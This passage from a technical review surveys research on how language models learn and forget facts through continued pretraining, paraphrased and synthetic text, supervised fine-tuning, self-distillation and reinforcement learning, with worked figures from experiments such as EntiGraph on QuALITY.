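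If a is 0.25, the model loses a quarter of the gain each time the number of steps since the last exposure grows tenfold, so it forgets quickly at first and slowly later. In the version that had read 500 billion tokens, a for sentences taken directly from the documents was 0.25 after exact copies and 0.21 after paraphrases. The fitted lines imply that about 30% of the gain was left after 1,500 steps in both cases.

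After exact copies, the line for these sentences reaches zero at about 100 billion tokens. Chang and colleagues argue that a model will never learn a fact that appears less often than some such threshold, however long pretraining lasts. This would help explain why models recall long-tail facts poorly. A fact spread evenly through 15 trillion tokens would have to appear about 150 times to stay above the threshold. This estimate is very rough because the team measured forgetting over only about 6 billion tokens and extended the line from there. They expect the threshold to differ between kinds of facts.

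With batches of 128 sequences, each exposure brought a larger gain but the model forgot it sooner, and the line for the remaining gain reached zero at about 3 billion tokens. A company that trains repeatedly on its own files stays far below this limit, because one pass usually takes only millions of tokens. The risk of forgetting comes when training moves on to something else, such as another department's files.

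Tests on a finished model can hide this forgetting. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes a pretraining run of OLMo 2 in which each test document appeared once. In the finished model, early documents had left as strong a trace as late ones, which suggested no forgetting over 45 billion tokens. But versions of the model saved during the run showed that most of each trace had faded. The traces of late documents had less time to fade, but they were weaker to begin with because the training steps were smaller by then, and the two effects cancelled out.

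Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, tested how much text it takes to teach a model such a document by the end of pretraining. They had GPT-4.1 nano reword each of four texts from the earlier study 10,000 times, then pretrained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens. Every 1,000 steps, a program measured the probability the model gave to the answers to questions about the texts, and adjusted how many rewordings it added to the next stretch of training. The rewordings of each text took up about 6.5 million tokens, or 0.003% of the training data, and the finished model answered 25% of the questions correctly. If a rewording has about 500 tokens, that is roughly 13,000 exposures per text. A better schedule would probably need fewer, since the program started adding text early in the run, when the model still had plenty of time to forget it.

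### Does rewording help?

In the biography experiments, five varied versions of each person's biography raised accuracy from 9.7% to 96.6%. Chang and colleagues instead found that exact copies produced larger gains than paraphrases on all three kinds of test sentence, even the reworded ones. The gains from copies faded slightly faster, so 1,000 steps after the last insertion the two groups of documents were at a similar level. In the version of the model trained on 1.5 trillion tokens, the decay constant for reworded sentences was 0.21 in both groups.

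To try to explain the conflict, Lee and colleagues trained OLMo 2 models on six documents, varying the batch size and filling the rest of each batch with general text. With 64 sequences per batch, repeating the original document helped for about 20 exposures, after which the 7-billion-parameter model overfitted and its scores fell sharply. Alternating the original with nine paraphrases kept the scores rising for about 40 exposures. With 256 sequences per batch, the original did nearly as well as the paraphrases on questions that required inference, and slightly better on plain facts. The 1-billion-parameter model did slightly worse with paraphrases.

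Their explanation is that a large batch contains more general text, which already prevents overfitting, so paraphrases help little. The two earlier experiments did use very different batch sizes. Allen-Zhu and Li used batches of about 49,000 tokens, and those in the OLMo experiment were 85 times larger.

Batch size is probably not the whole explanation, because the biography models read no general text at any batch size. A biography model also read a single fixed text about 540 times, while OLMo read each copy ten times and may have stopped before repetition began to do harm. The tests also differed in how much context they gave. One of the reworded sentences about Mars still mentions its sub-planets and its political transformation before the model has to supply "Zorgon's leadership", so a model that had tied Zorgon to those details could complete it. The question about Anya's employer gave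 only her name, so links to other details could not help.

O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts one after another, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. Each batch contained one training example and no general text. One method repeated the statement of each fact in two fixed formats. The other used 24 different examples of each fact, including rewordings, questions with answers, and consequences of the fact. After the last fact, the model correctly answered 1% of questions about the first nineteen when trained on repeated statements, and 46% when trained on varied examples.

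The team then varied how the model learned one fact and how it learned the ten that followed. The model correctly answered about 8 or 9% of questions about the first fact when the later facts came as repeated statements, and 44 to 48% when they came as varied examples. How it had learned the first fact made no clear difference. The harm from repeating one sentence therefore fell mostly on facts the model had learned earlier. This may be because repetition changed the weights more than varied examples did, which the team did not rule out.

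Heavy repetition can also harm a model's general ability. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) describes pretraining runs in which repeated documents made up a tenth of the tokens in every run. Loss on other text was worst when a medium-sized set of documents was repeated an intermediate number of times. In the worst case at the largest scale, the model did only as well as one trained without repetition using two-thirds of the computation. A very small set repeated many times did less harm, so this may be less of a risk for a company with a single manual.

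### The same facts in other forms

A paraphrase changes a document's words but keeps its form. When a research paper attracts attention, people write tutorials, blog posts and forum answers that explain its content differently. Lee and colleagues call these auxiliary views and tested whether models learn more from them than from paraphrases.

The main experiment used 36 documents: twelve computer science papers, twelve opinions from US federal appeals courts and twelve medical case reports. All appeared after OLMo 2's training data cutoff, and a search of its pretraining text found no trace of them. GPT-5-mini turned each document into textbook chapters, blog posts, and questions and answers in the style of the website Stack Exchange. For example, one question generated from a paper on training chat models from human preferences asks why a term cancels out of the derivation, and the answer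 gives the algebra.

The team trained models with 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters for 100 steps, inserting the documents at every step. They compared the original text, the original with nine paraphrases, the paraphrases with auxiliary views, and auxiliary views alone. Each version used the same total of about 41 million tokens about the documents. In the version with only the original text, each document therefore appeared nearly 200 times.

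Most of these runs used a new learning-rate schedule and batches of 256 sequences. In one test, the team stayed closer to real pretraining by resuming the 7-billion-parameter model's original run, with its own data and batches of 1,024 sequences. The last column of the results table shows the average log-probability of the missing words in the factual statements, where higher (less negative) is better.

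| Training text | Factual multiple choice | Inference multiple choice | Log-probability of factual answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the model before training) | 0.343 | 0.413 | −16.30 |
| Original documents | 0.372 | 0.421 | −10.00 |
| Original and nine paraphrases | 0.375 | 0.417 | −10.33 |
| Paraphrases and auxiliary views | 0.403 | 0.492 | −9.56 |
| Auxiliary views only | 0.423 | 0.509 | −11.99 |

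The original documents barely helped. They raised accuracy on the 322 inference questions from 0.413 to 0.421, or about three more correct answers, while auxiliary views alone added about 31. On the 4,515 factual questions, the original documents added about 130 correct answers and auxiliary views alone about 360. Even the best version got more than half of the factual questions wrong after a hundred steps in which the documents took up a substantial part of the training.

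The best version gave the missing words a log-probability of −9.56 on average, or a probability of about 1 in 14,000. This was up from 1 in 12 million, but the model would still almost never produce such an answer unprompted.

Adding auxiliary views to the paraphrases raised the log-probability the model gave to factual statements, even though those statements stay close to the original wording and the model now read the original less often. Leaked answers can't explain the gain, because the auxiliary views contained only 33% of the exact phrases the model had to supply, against 70% in the originals. The model that read only auxiliary views was the best at recognising the right answer but worse at producing the exact words, so an organisation that needs its model to quote part numbers or legal wording should keep the original text in the training data.

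The advantage of auxiliary views was negligible at 1 billion parameters, appeared at 7 billion and grew with model size. In five other open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, adding auxiliary views to paraphrases raised factual multiple-choice accuracy by 1.2 to 3.3 points. The three forms worked about equally well, and a mixture was slightly better on most measures.

The model that writes the views does not need to know the subject. Lee and colleagues compared eleven configurations of generator models, and the trained model's factual accuracy stayed between 38.5% and 40.5%. The best result came from gpt-oss-20B, the generator that knew least about these subjects. Volume did seem to matter, since the trained model tended to do better when the generator wrote more text. These results come from only 36 documents. The team also warns that a weak generator might misread highly specialised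 material, which could easily happen with a company's internal files.

### When the loss falls and the facts disappear

In the table, training on the original documents gave better log-probabilities than training on auxiliary views alone, but worse scores on both multiple-choice tests. The loss is computed from log-probabilities, so a team that watched only the loss on the original text could choose the wrong training data or stop training at the wrong time.

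Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026), in *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, tested models on facts after every pass through the training text. They chose 100 people and places, collected 9,171 Wikipedia pages about them, and replaced each page with its newest revision. They wrote ten questions about each person or place and scored every answer by the share of the correct answer's words it contained. They also tracked general ability with questions on academic subjects and social situations. All training used low-rank adapters. The table shows the results for a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model.

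| Passes through the text | Perplexity | Score on facts | Score on general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | not given | 41% | 64% |
| 2 | 8.28 | 45% | 54% |
| 4 | 8.05 | 41% | 56% |
| 6 | 7.89 | 39% | 56% |
| 8 | 7.76 | 38% | 55% |
| 10 | 7.65 | 35% | 56% |

Perplexity improved with every pass, while the score on facts peaked early and ended below its starting point. Individual results fluctuated more than the averages show. The model would learn to answer six of the ten questions about a country, lose that knowledge a pass or two later, and sometimes regain it. It learned little about the less common names, although even these, such as Rafael Nadal, appeared in at least 1,000 of the original pretraining documents.

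Other models behaved differently. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters stayed close to its starting score of 52% while its perplexity fell steadily. Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters rose from 30% to 40% by the fourth pass and kept that gain to the tenth, but its general score fell from 50% to 26%. When the team trained this small model for 100 passes on just the 100 main pages, its score on facts peaked at 37 to 38% within five passes and then fell to 20 to 23%, lower than before training.

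Mousavi and colleagues conclude that loss is misaligned with learning. Their setup probably made this worse, because they used batches of two sequences, repeated the same wording on every pass and added no general text. Lee and colleagues saw repeated documents cause overfitting even with batches of 64 sequences that included general text. Penalising the model for drifting from its original predictions protected its general score but stopped it from learning much. Penalising it for drifting from the previous pass worked better. OLMo's score on facts rose to 49% after two passes, but was back at 42% by the tenth.

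A model can also stop answering questions about a fact correctly while still giving the fact's statement a high probability. By the end of O'Neill and colleagues' twenty-fact experiment, there were 54 cases in which the model trained on repeated statements failed every question about a fact. In these cases it still kept a median of 69% of the original gain in the statement's log-probability. Most of its wrong answers contained something from a fact it had learned later. So an organisation that trains a model on five manuals in turn could find that the loss on the first is still low, even though the model answers questions about it with details from the fifth.

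Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, give a mathematical reason to be cautious about perplexity. It depends on a model's confidence as well as its accuracy, so the model with the lower perplexity can be wrong more often. *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks* (2025) reports a similar mismatch when Llama-2 went through continued pretraining on twelve subjects, each closer to artificial intelligence than the last. The model's perplexity was often a misleading guide to what it knew about artificial intelligence.

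The practical alternative is to write questions about the source documents before training, test the model on them after every pass and keep the version that answers best. With OLMo, this would have meant stopping after about two passes, whereas choosing by lowest perplexity would have kept the version that answered worst. The organisation also needs a second set of questions to judge the chosen version, because that version's score on the first set will be partly due to luck.

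## Fine-tuning on unknown facts: slow learning, wrong answers and forgetting

When supervised fine-tuning uses questions whose answers are new to the model, the model learns those answers slowly and gets worse at questions it could already answer. This happens even though each pair of question and answer states a fact in the form in which staff will ask for it. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) measured both effects in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, using PaLM 2-S, the middle size in a family of Google models.

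### Sorting questions by what the model knows

The team used EntityQuestions, short questions built from Wikidata. Before any fine-tuning, they asked the model each question in ten different prompts, each with four example questions and answers. For every prompt, they recorded the model's most likely answer and 16 more drawn at random according to its probabilities. They used these 170 answers to sort the question into one of four categories.

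| Category | Which answers were correct | Example question and answer | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | The most likely answer, in all ten prompts | Who founded Science of Mind? Ernest Holmes | 24% |
| Maybe known | The most likely answer, in some prompts | What is the capital of Toledo District? Punta Gorda | 23% |
| Weakly known | Only some of the random answers | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? Journalist | 17% |
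| Unknown | None of the 170 | Where is Benedict located? Hubbard County | 36% |

Every fine-tuning set contained 6,142 questions, and only the share of unknown ones changed. Training ran for up to 50 passes, by which point the model answered every training question correctly. No subject or answer from the test questions appeared in the training set, so fine-tuning couldn't teach the model any test answers. Differences in test accuracy therefore reflect how well it could still use what it already knew.

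### Harmless until learned

Accuracy on a separate set of test questions peaked after five to ten passes. By then, the model had learned most of the known training examples but only a small fraction of the unknown ones. The unknown examples had done little or no harm so far, since training without them gave almost the same test accuracy. After 50 passes, training without them gave much higher test accuracy.

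The team fitted a formula to the results after every pass:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3K - 8.3U$$

K is the share of the training set made up of known examples the model has learned, and U is the same share for unknown examples. The formula explains 86% of the variation in accuracy. When half of the training set is unknown, it predicts an accuracy of 40.6% for a model that has learned all the known examples and none of the unknown ones, and 36.4% for a model that has learned everything. Measured accuracy was higher, but it fell by the same 4.2 points, from 43.0% to 38.8%.

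Accuracy also fell, though by less, on seven kinds of question that were missing from the training set, such as who founded a company. Training only on unknown examples did the most damage, with accuracy on highly known test questions falling from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8% after 50 passes.

Gekhman and colleagues recommend stopping training early or removing the unknown examples. Both measures protect the old facts by not teaching the new ones, so they suit a developer who wants a model to make better use of its existing knowledge, but not an organisation that is fine-tuning to add its own facts.

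A third option is to replace the unknown answers with "I don't know". With the half-unknown training set, the model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Its accuracy on the questions it answered did not fall with longer training. But it answered only about 36% of all the test questions correctly, down from 43.0%, so it also declined some questions it could have answered.

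The trade-off is similar for long answers. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) split 3,468 volunteer-written answers into separate claims. They questioned Qwen3-4B about each factual claim and removed those it could not consistently recall, about a fifth of the total. They then fine-tuned the model on the rewritten answers and asked it for biographies of 500 people. Wikipedia supported 56% of the model's claims, compared with 36% after fine-tuning on the original answers. Their figures imply that unsupported claims fell from about 9,000 to 2,000, but supported claims also halved, from 5,061 to 2,561. The model refused to write about 252 of the people, compared with four with the original answers.

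An organisation could run the same check after continued pretraining and fine-tune only on questions whose answers the model has learned from the documents. Questions the model sometimes gets right would probably be the most useful, since PaLM 2-S scored 43.6% after training on these "maybe known" examples and 40.5% after training on "highly known" ones.

Even fine-tuning only on maybe known questions causes some forgetting. When Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained Qwen2-7B this way in *Gradual Learning*, 3,192 of its 34,426 highly known questions became weakly known or unknown, while 2,459 of its 71,855 unknown questions became maybe or highly known. Llama 3 8B lost only 381 of its 34,739 highly known questions. Some of these changes are due to chance, because questions also moved between categories when the team retested a model without training it.

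### Three phases of learning

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) investigated why learning one fact damages others. They trained a 44-million-parameter model from scratch on an adapted version of Allen-Zhu and Li's invented biographies. Every sentence named the person, and the wording and order varied. They tested the model on wordings it had not seen for that person.

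They measured the loss only on the personal details and compared it with the loss of an ideal model that has learned how common each detail is but nothing about any individual. For example, if 300 universities are equally common, this model gives each a probability of 1/300, so its loss is ln 300, or about 5.7.

Learning had three phases. The model quickly learned the general distribution of details and reached the loss of the ideal model. Its loss then stayed at that level for a long time, a phase called the plateau. It began to learn which details belonged to which person only after the plateau. The plateau's length grew almost in proportion to the number of people, probably because the model has to train on text about the same person several times before it can link the details to that person.

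During the plateau, the model's attention layers learned to attend to the person's name when predicting a detail. Until they did, the training signal from a wrong prediction went mostly to other words, and the model could link few details to the name. To test this, the team trained a new model with its attention patterns replaced by those of a model that had already passed the plateau, and the new model had no plateau.

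The plateau was also shorter when a few people appeared more often than the rest. In a dataset of 128,000 people, a model that trained first on a subset and then on everyone got 94.9% of the details right. A model that trained on only 83,000 of them throughout learned nearly all of those people's details, which was 63.3% of the details for all 128,000. This may partly explain why adding celebrities to the biography dataset helped so much.

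### Confident errors about strangers

When the model began to learn about individuals, it also began to make confident errors about people who were not in its training data. Its loss on 16,000 such people rose above the ideal model's, which means it gave high probabilities to wrong details. It was less confident about them than about people it had learned about, so its confidence could help to detect these errors.

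These errors make later training harder. When a new person appears in the data, the model first has to unlearn a confident wrong prediction about them, and the updates that do this also change what it has learned about other people.

The team trained a model on facts about 64,000 people, then fine-tuned it on facts about new people. Within the first few hundred steps, the model lost much of what it knew about the original people and learned almost nothing about the new ones. It forgot more when there were more new people. With longer training, it did learn about the new people, and it never lost everything it knew about the original ones.

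Zucchet and colleagues then mixed biographies of the original people into the fine-tuning data, a form of replay. The early collapse still happened, but the model later recovered some of the lost facts. The collapse did not occur when they fine-tuned a model on people who had already appeared in its pretraining data. Its accuracy on the 120,000 people who had appeared least often rose from about 50% to nearly 70%. The damage therefore seems to come from adding new names rather than from further training itself.

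The attention patterns hardly changed during fine-tuning, so the model was still attending to the right parts of the text. The team therefore suspected the feed-forward layers, which seem to store most facts. They trained a tiny feed-forward network, with no attention, to link 8,192 random keys to values, and then taught it new pairs. It lost old pairs in much the same way as the language model. This shows that overwriting in feed-forward layers is enough to produce the effect, though it doesn't prove that the same thing happens in the full model.

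### A replication and a fix

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reproduced the forgetting in newer models. They fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 on 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown questions, then tested it on other highly known questions. Test accuracy peaked at 93% within the first two passes, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. They also repeated the training with parts of the model frozen.

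| Weights that training could change | Unknown training facts learned | Accuracy on other known facts |
|---|---|---|
| All | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| All, with no unknown facts in the training set | – | 95.8% |

Training only the feed-forward layers caused as much learning and forgetting as training the whole model, which agrees with the earlier experiment on invented people. Training only the attention layers preserved old facts but taught the model almost no new ones.

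To teach new facts without the forgetting, the team used self-distillation. They trained the model on the known questions for one pass, kept a frozen copy of it, and then continued with all the questions, using a loss with two parts:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda L_{\text{distill}}$$

The first part is the ordinary fine-tuning loss. The second measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the frozen copy on the same training examples, and the weight λ was 1. Accuracy on the other known facts fell by only about 2 points from its peak, and the model learned the new facts almost as well as before (a gap of under 1.5 points).

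Methods that limit changes to the weights worked much less well than self-distillation. Low-rank adapters, for example, left accuracy on known facts at 84% or less, compared with 91% for self-distillation. Self-distillation also helped on Alpaca, a set of general instructions with answers. Ordinary fine-tuning on 15,000 Alpaca examples lowered the model's factual accuracy by 7.4 points from its peak, while self-distillation lowered it by 1.7 points without making the model's answers worse. *MixSD* (2026) proposes a related method that takes part of the training text from the model's own predictions when the new fact is in the prompt. This keeps the text close to what the model would naturally write.

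Self-distillation solves forgetting. However, the team tested the model on new facts with the same questions they used in training, so these results do not show whether it could answer differently worded questions about those facts.

### Milan, Bergadena and Loc_fcfb46ee

Gekhman and colleagues suspected that unknown examples teach a model to answer without knowing. To test this against other explanations, Kaplan and colleagues taught models the countries of invented places. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena, and others had random identifiers, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. Both kinds should teach the same habit, and the model learned both completely. But with a million new facts, places with realistic names lowered accuracy on known facts by 39 points, and those with random identifiers by at most 4.

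Limited capacity can't explain this difference either, because both sets had the same number of facts. At about 8 bits per country, a million answers take up 8 million bits, about 0.3% of the 3 billion bits that a model of this size could hold at 2 bits per parameter.

The team's explanation is that similar names share storage. In their simplified model of a feed-forward memory, learning one new fact changes the score of an answer y to a question about an old subject by:

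$$\Delta s_y = \eta \, \langle u_y, u_a - \bar{u} \rangle \, \langle k_{\text{new}}, k_{\text{old}} \rangle$$

Here η is the learning rate. The first product measures how strongly the training step pushes towards y. It depends on the output vectors of y and the new answer a, and on ū, the average output vector under the model's current predictions. The last product measures how similar the two subjects' internal vectors are. Bergadena's vector is close to Milan's, so teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also raises the score of "Greece" for Milan. After enough such changes, the model may answer that Milan is in Greece. A random identifier's vector is less similar to Milan's, so training on it changes that score much less.

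A further experiment supported this. The team replaced one or two pieces of each invented name with random characters, and the model forgot less as the names became less like those of real cities. With 10,000 new facts, forgetting was 10.3 points for the full names, 7.2 with one piece replaced, 3.8 with two, and 2.1 for random identifiers. All of these tests used a single kind of fact, so the sizes may differ for other kinds. Still, the results suggest that a company could teach a model new part numbers fairly safely, while teaching it about new products with ordinary names would make it forget more about similar products.

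### Why specialised models forget so little

These losses seem to conflict with Harmon and colleagues' finding that continued pretraining on code or mathematics causes only low to moderate forgetting, and less in larger models. Their question-by-question measure is strict, because gains on some questions can't hide losses on others. They also subtract the changes that lucky guessing would produce.

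Both results can be true because the training was so different. The coding and mathematics models were trained on very large amounts of web text, much of which probably repeated or resembled their earlier training data. In the experiments on invented people, further training on familiar people did not cause a collapse. But half of Kaplan's training questions were chosen because the model could not answer them.

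The timing of the tests also matters. The collapse in the invented-people experiment came early, and the model recovered some of the lost facts with replay. Harmon's team tested models after training had finished, so the models had far more time to recover.

Their tests were also more lenient, because the models reasoned step by step and then chose an answer from a list. Harmon and colleagues caution that a wrong answer after training may mean only that the fact has become harder to elicit.

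The benefit of size also fits the simplified memory model, which predicts less forgetting when a model's internal vectors are longer, as they usually are in larger models.

A small set of company documents resembles Kaplan's questions more than web-scale code, because it is full of names and facts the model has never seen and training on it is short. Without replay or self-distillation, losses are likely to be closer to 15 points than to the low figures for specialised models, especially if training continues until the model has learned every answer.

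### Examples that stay unlearned

Even long fine-tuning can leave part of the training data unlearned. In *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on ten datasets until the loss stopped improving, then tested them on the same examples. They turned each example into a multiple-choice question, asked it five times, and counted the example as unlearned if the model was wrong every time. On average, 15.3% of the examples were unlearned. The true share may be higher, because a model guessing at random among four options would be right at least once in five attempts about three-quarters of the time.

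PaLM 2-S, by contrast, learned all of its training examples, but their answers were very short and it trained on them for 50 passes. Training for that long did the most damage to its other knowledge.

The team identified five causes:

- The model lacks background knowledge that the example depends on.
- The example contradicts something the model firmly believes.
- Two examples in the training set contradict each other.
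- Later examples overwrite earlier ones.
- Rare or complicated examples get too little training.

To find the first cause, they tested whether the original model could answer questions about the facts behind an example that fine-tuning had failed to teach. If it couldn't, they used Wikidata, Google and another language model to collect about 20 documents on each unfamiliar name. They continued pretraining on a mix of one-fifth these documents and four-fifths general text, then repeated the fine-tuning. Accuracy on medical, legal and financial tests rose by 9.4 to 14.1 points, while fine-tuning for longer helped very little. The fixes for the last three causes added between 1.2 and 2.9 points.

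The large gain from extra documents supports the view that fine-tuning is a poor way to teach a model a new subject. But an organisation can't find 20 web pages about an internal system, so it would have to write or generate them.

The other causes are easier to deal with. For instance, training on examples sorted by date or department makes the model more likely to forget the first group as it learns the last. The team therefore shuffled all the data together and temporarily gave more weight to any group on which accuracy dropped.

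### Rewarding correct answers

In reinforcement learning, the model produces several answers itself instead of copying a given one. A program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely and the lower-scoring ones less likely.

Yang, Zang and colleagues (*Beyond Reasoning*, 2026) used this method to improve recall in models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The models answered short questions without reasoning first, and another model marked each answer right or wrong. The team removed test questions about facts that appeared in the training questions. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on Natural Questions rose from 30.2% to 46.4%, compared with 29.5% after supervised fine-tuning on the same training questions. Across three models and three test sets, the average relative gain was about 27%.

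Most of the gain came from facts the models already had. Before training, the team had asked each test question 128 times. Among questions where the model's most likely answer was wrong, training corrected about 84% of those it had answered correctly at least 65 times, but only 6 to 13% of those it had got wrong every time. Given 256 attempts, the original model could usually find the answers that the trained model gave on its first try. Reinforcement learning is therefore promising for helping a model give stored facts that it can't otherwise recall. All methods failed on SimpleQA, a set of very hard questions, of which the models answered only about 4 or 5% correctly before training.

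A model can only earn a reward for an answer it sometimes produces. If it gives the right answer with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts is right is:

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of answering correctly on each attempt, the chance that at least one of eight attempts is correct is about 0.08%. For a fact from a private manual, the chance per attempt is often far smaller, so almost every group of attempts contains only wrong answers.

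In *From Memorization to Absorption*, Hou, An and colleagues (2026) addressed this by adding the correct answer to each group of attempts. They taught Qwen3-4B the contents of 776 documents it did not know. The model first wrote short questions and answers from each sentence, and they fine-tuned it on these. It then wrote broader questions about whole documents, which they used for reinforcement learning, with eight attempts and the correct answer in each group.

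Training pushes towards answers that score above the group's average and away from those that score below it, with a strength equal to the difference. An answer can score 0.5 for the right format, up to 0.5 for wording close to the correct answer, and 1 for containing the key term. Suppose all eight attempts score 0.5 and the correct answer scores 2. The average of all nine is 0.67, so training pushes towards the correct answer with a strength of 1.33 and away from each attempt with a strength of 0.17. Once the model's own attempts all score 2, training no longer pushes towards or away from any answer.

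The table shows the percentage of correct answers to three kinds of question.

| Method | One fact | Several facts | Inference | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 11.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 4.3 |
| Best supervised method | 54.5 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 24.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, own attempts only | 5.3 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Reinforcement learning with the correct answer added | 52.5 | 21.2 | 31.7 | 35.1 |
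| No training, with passages from a search | 69.5 | 11.3 | 39.3 | 40.0 |
| No training, with the right document in the prompt | 76.5 | 34.8 | 36.6 | 49.3 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning left the model worse than no training. With the correct answer added, reinforcement learning scored about the same as the best supervised method on single facts, but it raised the score on inference questions from 7.1% to 31.7%, close to the untrained model's score when given the document. The broader questions alone don't explain the gain, because supervised fine-tuning on them averaged only 14.1%.

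The team also taught the model 252 articles in which they had replaced real facts with false ones. The supervised methods stopped improving after about 15 passes on these articles, though training continued to 50, and stayed well below reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning had a smaller advantage with Llama 3.2 3B, averaging 30.5% against 27.2% for the best supervised method.

Hou and colleagues also penalised the model for drifting from its original predictions, much as self-distillation does. They set the penalty at least 50 times higher than is usual in reinforcement learning, because teaching new facts changed the weights so much early in training. They tested only one round of documents and leave open whether a model trained this way would keep those facts after training on another set.

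## Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 265 articles and books

In *Synthetic Continued Pretraining*, Yang and colleagues used ordinary next-token training to try to teach the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 the contents of 265 articles and short books. They trained it first on the texts themselves, then on hundreds of times as much text that another model had written about them.

The articles and books come from QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension, and average about 5,000 tokens each. They include science fiction from Project Gutenberg and articles from *Slate* magazine, according to Yang and colleagues' conference slides. Each text has 10 to 20 multiple-choice questions with four options, for a total of 4,609 questions. Many were written for readers who had the text at hand ("What does the author think about..."), so the team added the title and author to every question.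 The prompt began with five sample questions about famous books such as *Moby-Dick*, and the model reasoned step by step before choosing an answer.

Before training on these texts, Llama 3 answered 39.49% of the questions correctly; guessing would score 25%. GPT-3.5 scored 44.81% and GPT-4 scored 51.30%. With the whole text in its prompt, GPT-4 scored 86.09%, so the texts contain most of the answers, and even a strong model had not learned many of them from the web.

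### Raw text and paraphrases

After training on the 1.3 million tokens of source text, Llama 3 scored 38.15%, slightly worse than before. The team had used a separate set of questions to tune the training, settling on four passes with 10% general web text mixed in. The drop is about 60 questions out of 4,609 and could be chance, but the test showed no sign that the model had learned anything from the training.

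Yang and colleagues suggest two reasons. The raw text covers a much narrower range than Llama 3's pretraining data, so training heavily on it may damage the model's general command of English. The text also states each fact in very few ways, which leads to problems such as the reversal curse.

They tested the second reason by adding variety. They had GPT-4 Turbo repeatedly reword every article in three styles: for a toddler, in the style of Wikipedia, and in language only a scholar would understand. They stopped at 38 million tokens, or about 29 versions of each text. Accuracy rose slowly as the amount of text grew, and it stayed clearly below the accuracy achieved with the same amount of a more varied kind of text. So variety matters, and rewording alone doesn't add enough of it.

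The QuALITY scores cannot test the first reason, damage to general ability, because a model with damaged English and a model that has learned nothing would both score badly. *Knowledge-Instruct*, by Ovadia, Brief and colleagues at Microsoft (2025), provides better evidence. They trained the chat version of Llama 3.1 on raw news articles, then on 10,000 general instructions to restore its ability to hold a conversation. Its score on school mathematics problems fell from 77.6% to 65.5%. Training on varied text in the style of Yang and colleagues lowered that score almost as much, to 67.1%, but taught the model far more than the raw articles did. So training on raw text does damage general ability, but that probably isn't the main reason it fails to teach facts.

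A third possible reason is that the model saw the facts too few times. It saw most of them four times, once per pass, while the biography models read each text hundreds of times. The settings the team chose from included more passes, but four worked best on the validation questions. The team also used small batches of 16 sequences with little general text, the conditions in which Lee and colleagues saw repetition cause overfitting soonest.

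### Writing about every pair of entities

The more varied text came from a two-step method called EntiGraph. In the first step, GPT-4 Turbo summarises one article and lists its entities, meaning the important people, places, objects and ideas in it. For "Defining Decay Down", an article by David Plotz about American dentistry, the list includes dentists, checkups, fluoride and enamel.

In the second step, the model receives the article again with two of these entities, such as fluoride and enamel. It rewrites the article's content twice, once emphasizing fluoride and once emphasizing enamel, then discusses how the two interact in the article. Every section has a heading that names the article. The team had the model do this for every pair of entities in each article and for some triplets. An article with 50 entities has 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triplets, so writing about every triplet would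 have produced far too much text.

The rewrites total 455 million tokens, about 350 times the length of the source, or an average of 1.7 million per article. Covering 50 entities pair by pair produces 2,450 partial rewrites of one article, which is consistent with the team's estimate of how many varied statements of a fact a model needs.

Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3 for two passes over this synthetic corpus, again mixing in 10% general web text. Training took about 41 hours on eight Nvidia H100 processors. The model's accuracy rose from 39.49% to 56.22%, above GPT-4's closed-book score. If it guessed at random on the questions it couldn't answer, the share it could answer rose from about 19% to about 42%.

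The team also trained models on random samples of the corpus, starting at about a million tokens. Each tenfold increase in text raised accuracy by roughly the same number of points, with no leveling off up to 455 million tokens.

EntiGraph probably beat the paraphrases because each of its passages is about a different entity. A paraphrase keeps the article's order and emphasis, while EntiGraph states the same fact in a passage about fluoride and again in one about dentists. Reordering the invented biographies probably helped in the same way, and the headings may do what repeating each person's full name did in the biographies. EntiGraph's advantage did not come from more original wording. In a sample of 100 articles, four-token sequences that also occur in the source made up 3.66% of EntiGraph's text and 3.04% of the paraphrases.

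### Checks on the generated text

GPT-4 Turbo is much stronger than Llama 3 8B, so the gains could have come from GPT-4's own knowledge. To test this, the team repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct writing the training text. Accuracy was lower for every amount of text but rose at the same rate, and with 334 million tokens the trained model still beat GPT-4's closed-book score. A model can therefore learn the articles from text written by a model of its own size, although a stronger writer improves accuracy.

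Yang and colleagues also checked 150 random sentences from the GPT-4 corpus by hand. About 53% were subjective, such as comments on an article's themes. The source articles supported 94.4% of the rest. They expect more errors with harder material such as research papers. An organisation would want to run the same check on its own synthetic corpus, since a wrong dosage or port number matters more than a wrong detail in a science fiction story.

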